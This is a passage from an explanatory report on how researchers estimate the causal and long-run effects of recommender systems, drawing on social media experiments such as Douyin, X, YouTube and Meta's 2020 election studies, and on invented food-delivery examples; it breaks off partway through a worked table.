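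The start date offers a better chance of seeing slow effects. A girl who turned 16 in January 2026 was barred for about a month, while a girl who turned 13 in December 2025 will be barred for three years. Researchers could survey girls from both groups at 17 and see whether those barred for longer have better mental health. But the younger group will turn 17 almost three years after the older one, and a lot else may have changed by then, including other technology. Comparing the same birth years in a country without such a rule would account for some of those changes.

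An interrupted time series for the whole country would also capture spillovers. If friends start meeting after school again because they can't use Instagram, a 16-year-old who still has an account may benefit too. A comparison of teenagers just under and just over 16 would miss that benefit.

The national series also has weaknesses. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, so families and companies had a year to adapt before it took effect. The start date fell just before the long summer holidays, when teenagers' sleep, stress and screen time change anyway, so researchers would need several earlier summers for comparison. A count of closed accounts would not measure the change in exposure, because one teenager may have had several accounts and may open another.

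These studies will measure the effect of losing an account, which takes away messages, followers, notifications and the ability to post as well as the personalised feed. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in and see what it recommends, and the feeds of 16-year-olds can stay unchanged. The University of Bristol briefing criticises policy debates for concentrating on access, harmful posts and screen time while neglecting repeated exposure through recommendations. If Australian teenagers become happier, it could be because they no longer see ranked feeds or because they no longer stay awake answering messages. If they don't become happier, ranking could still be harmful, because many of them may still be seeing ranked feeds.

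## Separating the recommender's effect from users' own choices

A customer opens a delivery app late at night and orders a burger. She may love burgers, or the burger bars may be the only places near her that are still open. A large photo or a bundle deal may have tempted her, or the app may have ranked the burger first. The order looks the same whether her taste, the items on offer, the interface or the ranking led to it.

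It may be impossible to divide a choice into a share due to the ranking and a share due to the user. Suppose someone using a food delivery app orders a burger only when she is in the mood for one and also sees one at the top of the screen. If either condition had been missing, she would have ordered something else, so each accounts for the whole order. Researchers can instead estimate how many fewer burgers people would order if the ranking changed and everything else stayed the same. To do so, they have to specify the new ranking.

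### Compared with what?

Claims about "the effect of the algorithm" have no definite meaning until someone specifies what the algorithm is being compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 dinners an app's customers eat are unhealthy.

| Alternative to the current app | Unhealthy dinners per 100 | Effect of the current app | Who might want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery app | 30 | +10 | A health ministry studying the national diet |
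| The same app without personalisation, showing everyone the most popular restaurants first | 45 | −5 | A regulator deciding whether users should be able to turn personalisation off |
| The same app with a personalised ranking that also rewards nutrition | 34 | +6 | A company deciding what to optimise |

On these figures, the company's algorithm improves people's diets compared with a list of bestsellers but worsens them compared with a ranking that nobody has built yet. The company and a critic could therefore truthfully make opposite claims about its effect.

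If the app without personalisation instead listed the nearest restaurants first, and this led to 38 unhealthy dinners, personalisation would look slightly harmful. On social media, researchers usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

Taste and ranking also influence each other over time. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a loop in which what people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first of these links. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani found some evidence for every link, mostly of small effects, but no study that had measured the whole loop in a consistent way. *Building Human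 Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise calls the effect of recommenders on people's preferences a major open problem.

Because of this loop, even a message aimed at users can change the recommender. In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a sleep reminder raised late-night use by 14.75% because of what the recommender learned from it. Anyone who saw only the usage figures might have concluded that users had defied the reminder.

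### Logging out of Douyin

An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, tested two of the alternatives at once. The researchers paid one group of users to give up personalised recommendations for four weeks and another to stop using the app, while a control group carried on as usual. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) gives the dates as 31 May to 26 June 2022 and the planned size as 75 people per group, drawn from universities and the general population.

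According to the summary in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, people who had given up personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group after the four weeks. They also thought worse of the app and rated their own efficiency at work or study more highly. People who had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in use once they were free to return, and their mental health was worse, which surprised the researchers. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised its opinions were. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the share of people who complied.

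Personalised Douyin therefore looks harmful compared with unpersonalised Douyin, but beneficial compared with no Douyin. Both could be true, because quitting and logging out took away different things. People who quit lost a source of entertainment while China still had strict Covid rules. People who logged out could still watch videos, but felt somewhat less drawn to the app.

The mental health result could also be a fluke. It conflicts with the American experiment mentioned earlier, in which paying people to leave Facebook improved their mental health. The registration lists at least seven kinds of outcome, which makes 14 comparisons for the two groups. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one "significant" result. With 75 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.46 standard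 deviations or more. The team also registered the study four weeks after the intervention ended.

The researchers then ran a larger trial from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, planned for 250 people per group, enough to detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations. The registration lists no results. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, the plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes the compliance checks. Each participant and the research team followed each other on Douyin so that a program could read the participant's online status eight times a day. Participants also sent weekly screenshots of their phone's screen-time report, and those in the two treatment groups earned an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each week they complied.

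Participants had to log out and watch as guests to switch off personalisation. Logging out also cut them off from their messages and the accounts they followed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the recommender's effect. Some personalisation may also have remained, because an app can tailor a guest's feed to what the same phone has just played.

The fall in later use also has more than one possible explanation. After four weeks without data, the recommender might have an outdated picture of the user and show her a less interesting feed when she returns. The plan includes a question about whether the recommendations got worse. People who quit Douyin also gave it no data for four weeks, yet their later use did not fall significantly, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

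Other experiments that turned personalisation off were shorter or measured different things. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a two-week trial with 612 people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. Problematic use fell, but mental health did not measurably change. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users switched to a less personalised feed for a week. They used the app less and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Gong and Li, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, report that turning recommendations off made young men in China more patient and had no effect on young women. There is fairly consistent evidence that personalisation increases use, but little so far that it damages mental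 health.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Much larger experiments have tested how ranking affects political attitudes. Politics is very different from diet, but the attribution problem is the same.

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of trials. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards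 the other. A companion paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reports that cutting the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These experiments compared people who had used ranked feeds for years with similar people who switched to a chronological feed for a few months while everyone else kept the ranked one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the algorithm still influences a chronological feed. Earlier recommendations may have shaped whom the user follows, and the user's friends reshare posts that their own ranked feeds have shown them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that such a trial cannot capture any change in what people post that results from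 the ranking rewarding certain posts. The control group's feed was also unusual, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment.

In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, project leaders Stroud and Tucker say they do not know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggest that the change may have been too brief, or may have come too late on platforms that had existed for many years.

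### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

If earlier recommendations have already had their effect, switching an algorithm off might change little even though switching it on had changed a lot. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans in the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

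| Effect in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18* | −0.01 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

*Asterisks mark effects that are significant at the 5% level.*

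Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. If switching it off had fully reversed this shift, opinions on policy and current events would have moved by −0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching it off, calculated from the reported p-value, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal.

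Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Users still follow these accounts after they leave the ranked feed. If these users had gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would still have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

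The two groups of users differed before the experiment, though. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it deliberately and were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that, for example, people who like to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithm.

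If their explanation is right, experiments that turn a recommender off will tend to underestimate its effect. The woman in Sydney from the earlier example placed two of her six monthly orders from the ranked list and four by searching for a noodle shop. If the app first recommended that shop to her a year ago, the recommender contributed to all six orders, but turning it off today would directly affect only two.

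Seven weeks may also have been too short for some outcomes to change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift fairly quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change.

### Rankings that researchers wrote themselves

In a third group of experiments, researchers keep the platform and the personalisation but change what the ranking favours. They can now do this without the company's help, using a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it.

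In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts reduced affective polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

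*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. The trial lasted six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

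On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, roughly the amount it rises in the United States in two and a half years. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing did not detectably change. The effect on polarisation was significant only at the 5% level in a study with ten main outcomes, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes it more credible.

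Stray and colleagues suspect their results would last as long as the new rankings stayed in place, because users generally take about three months to adjust to an algorithm change. That figure comes from industry experience, and it may not hold for attitudes, let alone for body weight. They also expect a platform could achieve more by changing the ranking for everyone. Their extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and it gave politicians and other prominent accounts no reason to post differently.

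Researchers who use an extension still depend on the company for the control group's feed, which can change without warning. Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design, lets outsiders supply the whole algorithm. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election. The researchers built the engagement-based feed as well as its alternatives. The engagement-based feed increased political content and moral outrage, and left people worse at judging social norms. Diversified and chronological feeds exposed people to less contentious material.

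### Bots that imitate a viewer and then stop choosing

Experiments with volunteers rarely include people with extreme habits, who may be most at risk. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using automated accounts that copied real people. The researchers wanted to know whether YouTube leads people to highly partisan videos or people seek them out.

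From the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos that real people had watched. Of these, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right content. They then followed the same steps for each sequence:

1. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos in the original order, so YouTube has the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person watched.
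3. The other three stop imitating the person and only follow recommendations. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers score each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculate

user preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

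A positive result means that the real person watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied to someone who followed its recommendations blindly.

The gap was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first half. For the bot that played the top sidebar video, each extra far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003, so thirty would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than the standard deviation of the partisanship scores. The gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos, so the bots did not gradually drift towards the extremes.

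In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence. They limit this conclusion to the period since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so they cannot rule out that a slower experiment would have given different results.

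The main objection is that earlier recommendations may have shaped users' preferences. Suppose that the videos a woman watched had an average partisanship score of 0.05 when she joined YouTube, and that years of recommendations raised it to 0.20. If the recommender on its own would now give her videos with an average of 0.12, the formula gives a preference of 0.08 and the recommender appears to moderate her viewing, even though it caused the whole increase of 0.15. The finding that X's algorithm changes whom people follow makes it more plausible that recommendations shape preferences in this way. However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that tracked real YouTube users for many months and found no average increase in their consumption of radical content.

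The comparison also can't show what the real person would have watched without YouTube's recommendations, because that person saw them too and may have clicked on some. If a homepage shows one extreme video and fourteen mild ones, a bot that picks at random plays the extreme video one time in fifteen, while a person with a taste for such videos might play it every time. The bot's viewing would look moderate even if the person would never have found those extreme videos without the homepage. The bots show only that blindly following YouTube's recommendations leads to more moderate viewing than real people's choices do.

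A delivery version of this experiment would be expensive, since a bot that imitates a diner has to buy dinner.

### Simulated diners

It is cheaper to simulate the users as well. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao and Wang (2021) begin by asking how to check whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating habits or merely reflects what users like. They run a recommender on artificial users whose behaviour they specify, so they know the users' tastes exactly and can separate those tastes from the recommender's effect. They can also study unusual users, not just the average one. Yao and Wang used this method to study how a bias towards popular items develops over time, both on a set of film ratings and on a large commercial recommender. They did not test it on food.

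A toy version for food shows how the method works. An app's home screen starts with equal numbers of burgers and salads. The simulated customers like burgers slightly more, so their odds of ordering one are 4/3 times the ratio of burgers to salads on the screen. After each round, the app adjusts the screen to match the orders it has just received. The odds of ordering a burger are then

odds in round n = (4/3)ⁿ

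If the screen had stayed evenly split, burgers would have made up 57.1% of orders in every round. With the recommender, they make up 94.7% by the tenth round, so its effect is 37.6 percentage points. Simulated customers with no preference still order burgers half the time, which shows that this recommender amplifies tastes without favouring burgers.

Suppose that customers search for half of their meals and choose those by taste alone. By the tenth round, burgers make up only 63.5% of orders, and the recommender's effect shrinks to 6.4 points. Both simulations use the same algorithm, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how people behave.

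Both versions of the simulation also keep the customers' tastes fixed, so neither could show that the app had given anyone a taste for burgers. A programmer could add a rule that people come to like what they eat often. The simulated app would then change people's tastes, but only because of that rule. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe a feedback loop in which one link depends on the algorithm and two depend on people. A simulation can test the first link, but its programmer has to assume the other two.

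Real data can replace some of the assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, modelling what users see separately from how they react to it. The switch reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but increased it in about a third of the months. In the simulated feed, users could see only prominent accounts that they had already retweeted. If an algorithm had introduced them to those accounts, the simulation would not fully remove its influence.

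Simulations can still help researchers decide what to measure. In the toy example, the size of the effect depends heavily on how often customers search instead of choosing from the home screen, and a delivery company could look that up in its own logs.

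## Estimating effects that build up over months and years

The ranking trials described so far lasted between one week and six months. Whether that is long enough to reveal a harm depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how fast it wears off.

### What a four-week test can catch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery app's ranking adds 20 grams a week to the average user's weight. Heavier bodies burn more energy, so 2% of the accumulated gain disappears each week. The gain then follows the rule

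gain this week = r × gain last week + b

where b is the weekly addition (20 grams) and r is the share of the earlier gain that remains (0.98). The gain levels off when the weekly loss equals the weekly addition, at b ÷ (1 − r), or 1 kilogram. After n weeks of constant exposure, the share of this final effect that has appeared is

share = 1 − rⁿ

| Length of test | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 | r = 0.995 |
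|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 weeks | 34% | 8% | 2% |
| 12 weeks | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 1 year | over 99% | 65% | 23% |
| 2 years | over 99% | 88% | 41% |

In the example, users have gained 78 grams after four weeks and 650 grams after a year. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a four-week trial would need about 70 times as many people as a one-year trial to detect the gain.

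The company can't simply scale up the four-week result, because it doesn't know r, the share of the accumulated gain that users lose each week. If r were 10% instead of 2%, users would gain 69 grams in four weeks, only 9 grams less, a difference the test could hardly detect. But their weight would level off after a gain of 200 grams instead of 1 kilogram.

The same arithmetic applies when exposure stops. If someone who has used the app for years stops using it for four weeks, only 8% of the accumulated effect will have faded. Experiments that pay people to quit a platform for a month therefore mostly measure effects that fade quickly.

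### How long phone habits last

Few studies have estimated anything like r for a digital product. One that did is an experiment on smartphone use by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*. They treat habit as a stock of past use:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

The parameter ρ determines how much of the past carries over, and each unit of habit raises use by an amount λ.

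From March to July 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the following three weeks.

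Allcott and colleagues calculate from this decline that ρ is about 0.3 and λ about 1.15 for three-week periods. An extra minute a day in one period therefore adds about 0.34 minutes a day (0.3 × 1.15) in the next. After that, about 64% of the effect remains after each further three-week period, equivalent to roughly 86% after each week.

These estimates imply that the effect of a permanent change on use would roughly double as habits adjust. A three-week test would show about half of the final effect, and the last three weeks of a twelve-week test would show 87%. On this evidence, phone habits take months to build up rather than years. Harms that result from that use, such as poor grades or weight gain, could take longer.

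The doubling is the model's prediction, and another part of the experiment casts some doubt on it. The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. According to the model, the reduction should have grown to 48 minutes, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes by the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have waned, or that habits respond differently to such tools than to money.

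It is also unclear what carried over from one period to the next. Besides habit, the researchers mention learning, as well as friendships that fade online when people neglect them. The platforms' recommenders may also have had less recent data on people who had cut down, and so shown them less tempting feeds.

In a later brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, and that the participants were adults with an average age of 34. The payments improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, so they provide little evidence about slower changes.

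### Effects that fade, grow or change direction

A short test overestimates a new feature's lasting effect if interest in the feature wears off, and underestimates it if people engage with the feature more as time goes on. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the first pattern *novelty* and the second *primacy*.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Effects that shrink over time and effects that grow are both common in its examples. When Pinterest began putting notification badges on its app icon, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In an advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On social media, changes to ranking typically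 take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily users. If such effects follow the stock model, r is about 0.85, and a two-week test would measure just over a quarter of the final effect.

Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

Occasionally an effect changes direction over time. Facebook once removed several quality filters, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found the reverse pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

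Most of the experts considered such reversals rare. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. This is less reassuring for people concerned with health than for companies, because two months is still short and the outcomes were commercial. The experts also identified changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and a recommender that harms people probably does so through the quality of what it shows.

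The only experiment on how repeated nudges wear off in online food ordering lasted three consecutive days. Preiner, Peer and Lotan (2026), in *Beyond one-shot nudges*, asked 154 Israeli adults to choose a lunch each day from a mock delivery site. Nobody received the food. One group saw a running score of how much of their basket was healthy. A second group saw a menu where two thirds of the main and side dishes were healthy, instead of one third. A third group got both changes, and a control group got neither.

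Changing the menu made orders healthier by about 1.1 points on a scale from 3 to 12, whether or not people also saw the score. One would expect roughly this increase even if customers chose at random, because raising the share of healthy main dishes from one third to two thirds adds one point to a random order on average. The score alone had no detectable effect.

On the third day, the group with both changes scored 24% higher than the control group, whose orders had become less healthy since the day before. Preiner and colleagues conclude that combining the nudges helps sustain healthy choices. However, an overall test of whether the groups changed differently over time was not significant (p = 0.16), and three hypothetical lunch orders are too few to show what people would do after ordering every week for a year.

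The consequences of a change in behaviour can outlast the change itself. Suppose that the ranking in the first example stops influencing orders after 12 weeks because users tire of burgers. By then they have gained 215 grams. A year later, they order what they would have ordered without the ranking, but they still weigh 75 grams more than they would have.

### Keeping some users on the old version

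The most direct way to measure a long-run effect is to run a *holdout*, in which a company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an older or non-personalised version for months or years. A holdout would have revealed the combined effect of the twenty updates in the earlier example, which the separate tests missed.

The holdout group can be small. If the energy in customers' average orders has a standard deviation of 400 kilocalories, comparing 10,000 held-out people with millions of others could reliably detect a difference of about 11 kilocalories. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. They know of at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. Facebook tested a change to its notifications for over a year.

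Maintaining the old version for the holdout is harder than it sounds. A delivery recommender that nobody retrains will soon have no data on new restaurants. If engineers retrain it, most of the training data will come from customers on the new version, so the new version will partly influence the holdout's recommendations. The company can reduce this influence by training the holdout's model only on the holdout's orders, but 10,000 customers may not supply enough data for a good recommender.

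Like other experiments on individuals, a holdout tends to miss spillovers. If the new ranking favours large portions, for example, restaurants may start serving them to people in the holdout too.

The company would have to survey or weigh everyone it originally assigned in the holdout experiment, including people who have since deleted the app. Otherwise it would miss customers who deleted the app because it harmed them.

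### What users learned and what the system learned

Google wanted to know whether showing more search ads teaches people to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe ways to measure this learning separately from the immediate effect of having more ads on the page.

In one design, a test group sees more ads than a control group for several weeks. Both groups then see the same number during a *post-period*. If the test group still clicks less often, the earlier ads must have changed its behaviour.

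The other design, called *cookie-cookie-day* after the browser files that identify users, tracks learning while the test is running. One group sees the new page every day. Each day, Google also shows the new page to a fresh random sample from a second pool, whose members see the old page the rest of the time. The first group and that day's sample see the same kind of page, so any difference in their clicks comes from their past experience.

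According to the paper *Focus on the Long-Term*, people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. A 2022 blog post about the paper, with the same title, reports that Google halved the advertising on mobile devices as a result. Extra ads had raised revenue in the short term but lowered it in the long term. Sigerson and colleagues add that the effects in Google's experiments followed a simple exponential curve, rising steeply at first and then levelling off, as the stock model predicts.

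With a personalised feed, these designs no longer isolate what users have learned. Suppose a delivery app tries a health-first ranking on some customers for eight weeks and then returns everyone to the usual ranking. The customers in the test group have had a different experience, but the recommender also has different data on them. Let Y(h, f) be the healthy orders of a person with history h who sees a feed based on history f, with 1 for the test group's history and 0 for the control group's. The difference in the post-period is

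Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The first bracket is the change in the customers, and the second is the change in what the app shows them. The design measures user learning only if the second bracket is zero, as it would be if the feed ignored customers' histories. The same condition applies to cookie-cookie-day, where the two groups also arrive with different histories.

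One remedy is to show both groups the same non-personalised list during the measurement. Suppose that, after the test, salads make up 24% of the test group's orders and 20% of the control group's under the usual ranking, but 21.5% and 20% under the identical list. The customers' own tastes would then account for about 1.5 of the 4 percentage points, and the recommender's data for the other 2.5. A researcher predicting the app's effect on people's diets needs the full 4-point difference. The split helps in deciding what to fix, because deleting the recommender's data would leave the customers' changed tastes in place.

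### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The field experiment on late-night use by Luo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how large the system's part may be. In spring 2022, one of China's biggest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of those recommendations, on a single day.

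The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, total use was 2.18% higher in the group with the boost, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher. Over the next six weeks, total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher before the difference disappeared. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Roughly 70% of the extra time people spent on the app therefore came after the campaign ended. The effect on night use was also hard to extrapolate, because it had at least halved by the week after the campaign but then declined slowly. Someone who assumed that it would keep halving every week would have predicted an effect of about 0.05% in week eight.

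Luo and colleagues believe the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. They think the reminders prompted reactions that revealed this taste, and the system adjusted those users' feeds accordingly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the test group's recommendations, and books and cars a smaller one. The categories that gained were generally those that fans of celebrity videos already watched. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, did not change.

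The evidence that the campaign raised use is strong. The published standard errors treat eight days of data from one user as if they came from eight people. Correcting this would make the standard errors less than three times as large, and the results for the campaign week would still be clearly significant.

The explanation is less certain. Only 18.5% of the test group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the people the boost reached, their night use rose by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one clip of less than 30 seconds. After the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while that of games rose by 3.9%. The recommender also takes the time of day into account. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m., a group that stays up later will see more of both, even if the system has learned nothing new about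 anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out another explanation, that the celebrities made users fonder of the platform as a whole.

The campaign may have affected control users too, since the recommender learns from everyone's data. The true effect would then be larger than the estimate.

### Predicting the long run from early measurements

A company that can't wait two years for a result may try to predict it. A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a way to combine several of them into a *surrogate index*, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) summarises. Researchers first use historical data to learn how early measurements predict the long-term outcome. They then predict that outcome for everyone in a short experiment and compare the average predictions for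 the treatment and control groups.

Suppose that, in past records, customers who ordered 100 more kilocalories a day in their first month weighed 2 kilograms more two years later. If a new ranking cuts first-month orders by 20 kilocalories a day, the index predicts that customers will weigh 0.4 kilograms less after two years.

This prediction requires *surrogacy*, meaning that the ranking affects later weight only through the early measurements. If the ranking also led people to eat later at night, and this made them gain weight, the index would miss it. The prediction also requires *comparability*, meaning that the relation between early orders and later weight is the same in the experiment as in the historical data. The relation must also be causal. Customers who order large meals may have sedentary jobs, and would be heavier whatever the app showed them.

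The method has worked for revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), surrogate index estimates based on one month of data matched estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Results were less encouraging at Pandora, where researchers ran a 21-month experiment and tried a range of methods for estimating long-term effects from non-experimental data. Many of the methods gave biased answers, some with the wrong sign. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones. For body weight, there may be no suitable records, because delivery companies don't collect that data from their customers.

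A surrogate becomes especially unreliable once a recommender is trained to improve it. Suppose the company starts rewarding its ranking model for low-calorie orders, and the model comes to promote small portions. Recorded orders fall by 60 kilocalories a day, so the index predicts a loss of 1.2 kilograms. But customers are still hungry later and eat 55 kilocalories of biscuits, which the app never records. In the historical data, people who placed light orders tended to eat little. The new ranking makes orders lighter but barely changes how much customers eat, so neither surrogacy nor comparability still holds.

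Direct evidence on this problem is scarce. The closest case is Facebook's experiment with its quality filters, in which a ranking less restricted in optimising for clicks raised activity for a month but lowered it after two years. A company could guard against the problem by keeping at least one early measurement out of the training objective and regularly checking the index against a long holdout.

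### When yesterday's clicks choose today's screen

Without an experiment, researchers have to deal with the feedback loop between orders and recommendations. Past orders confound the current screen's effect, but they are also a result of earlier screens. The estimate of the cumulative effect is therefore wrong whether or not researchers adjust for past orders, as with the man in the earlier example who deletes his app after gaining weight.

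A hypothetical two-month example illustrates this. In the first month, an app randomly assigns 1,000 new customers to see a screen full of burgers and another 1,000 to see a mixed screen. Of those shown the burger screen, 60% develop a burger habit because of it, compared with 20% of those shown the mixed screen. In the second month, the recommender chooses the screen, showing burgers to 80% of people with the habit and 20% of those without it. The habit adds 1 kilogram to a person's weight, and seeing the burger screen in the second month adds 0.5 kilograms.

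Two months of burger screens therefore add an average of 0.9 kilograms compared with two months of mixed screens. Of this, 0.4 kilograms comes through the habit, which 40 percentage points more people have, and 0.5 kilograms is a direct effect of the screens.

| Screens in both months | Burger habit | People | Gain (kg) | Multiplier | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Yes | 480 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 600 |
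| Burgers | No | 80 | 0.5 | 5 | 400 |
| Mixed | Yes | 40 | 1.0 | 5 | 200 |
| Mixed | No | 640 | 0 | 1.25 | 800 |

*The other 760 people saw one screen in the first month and the other in the second.*

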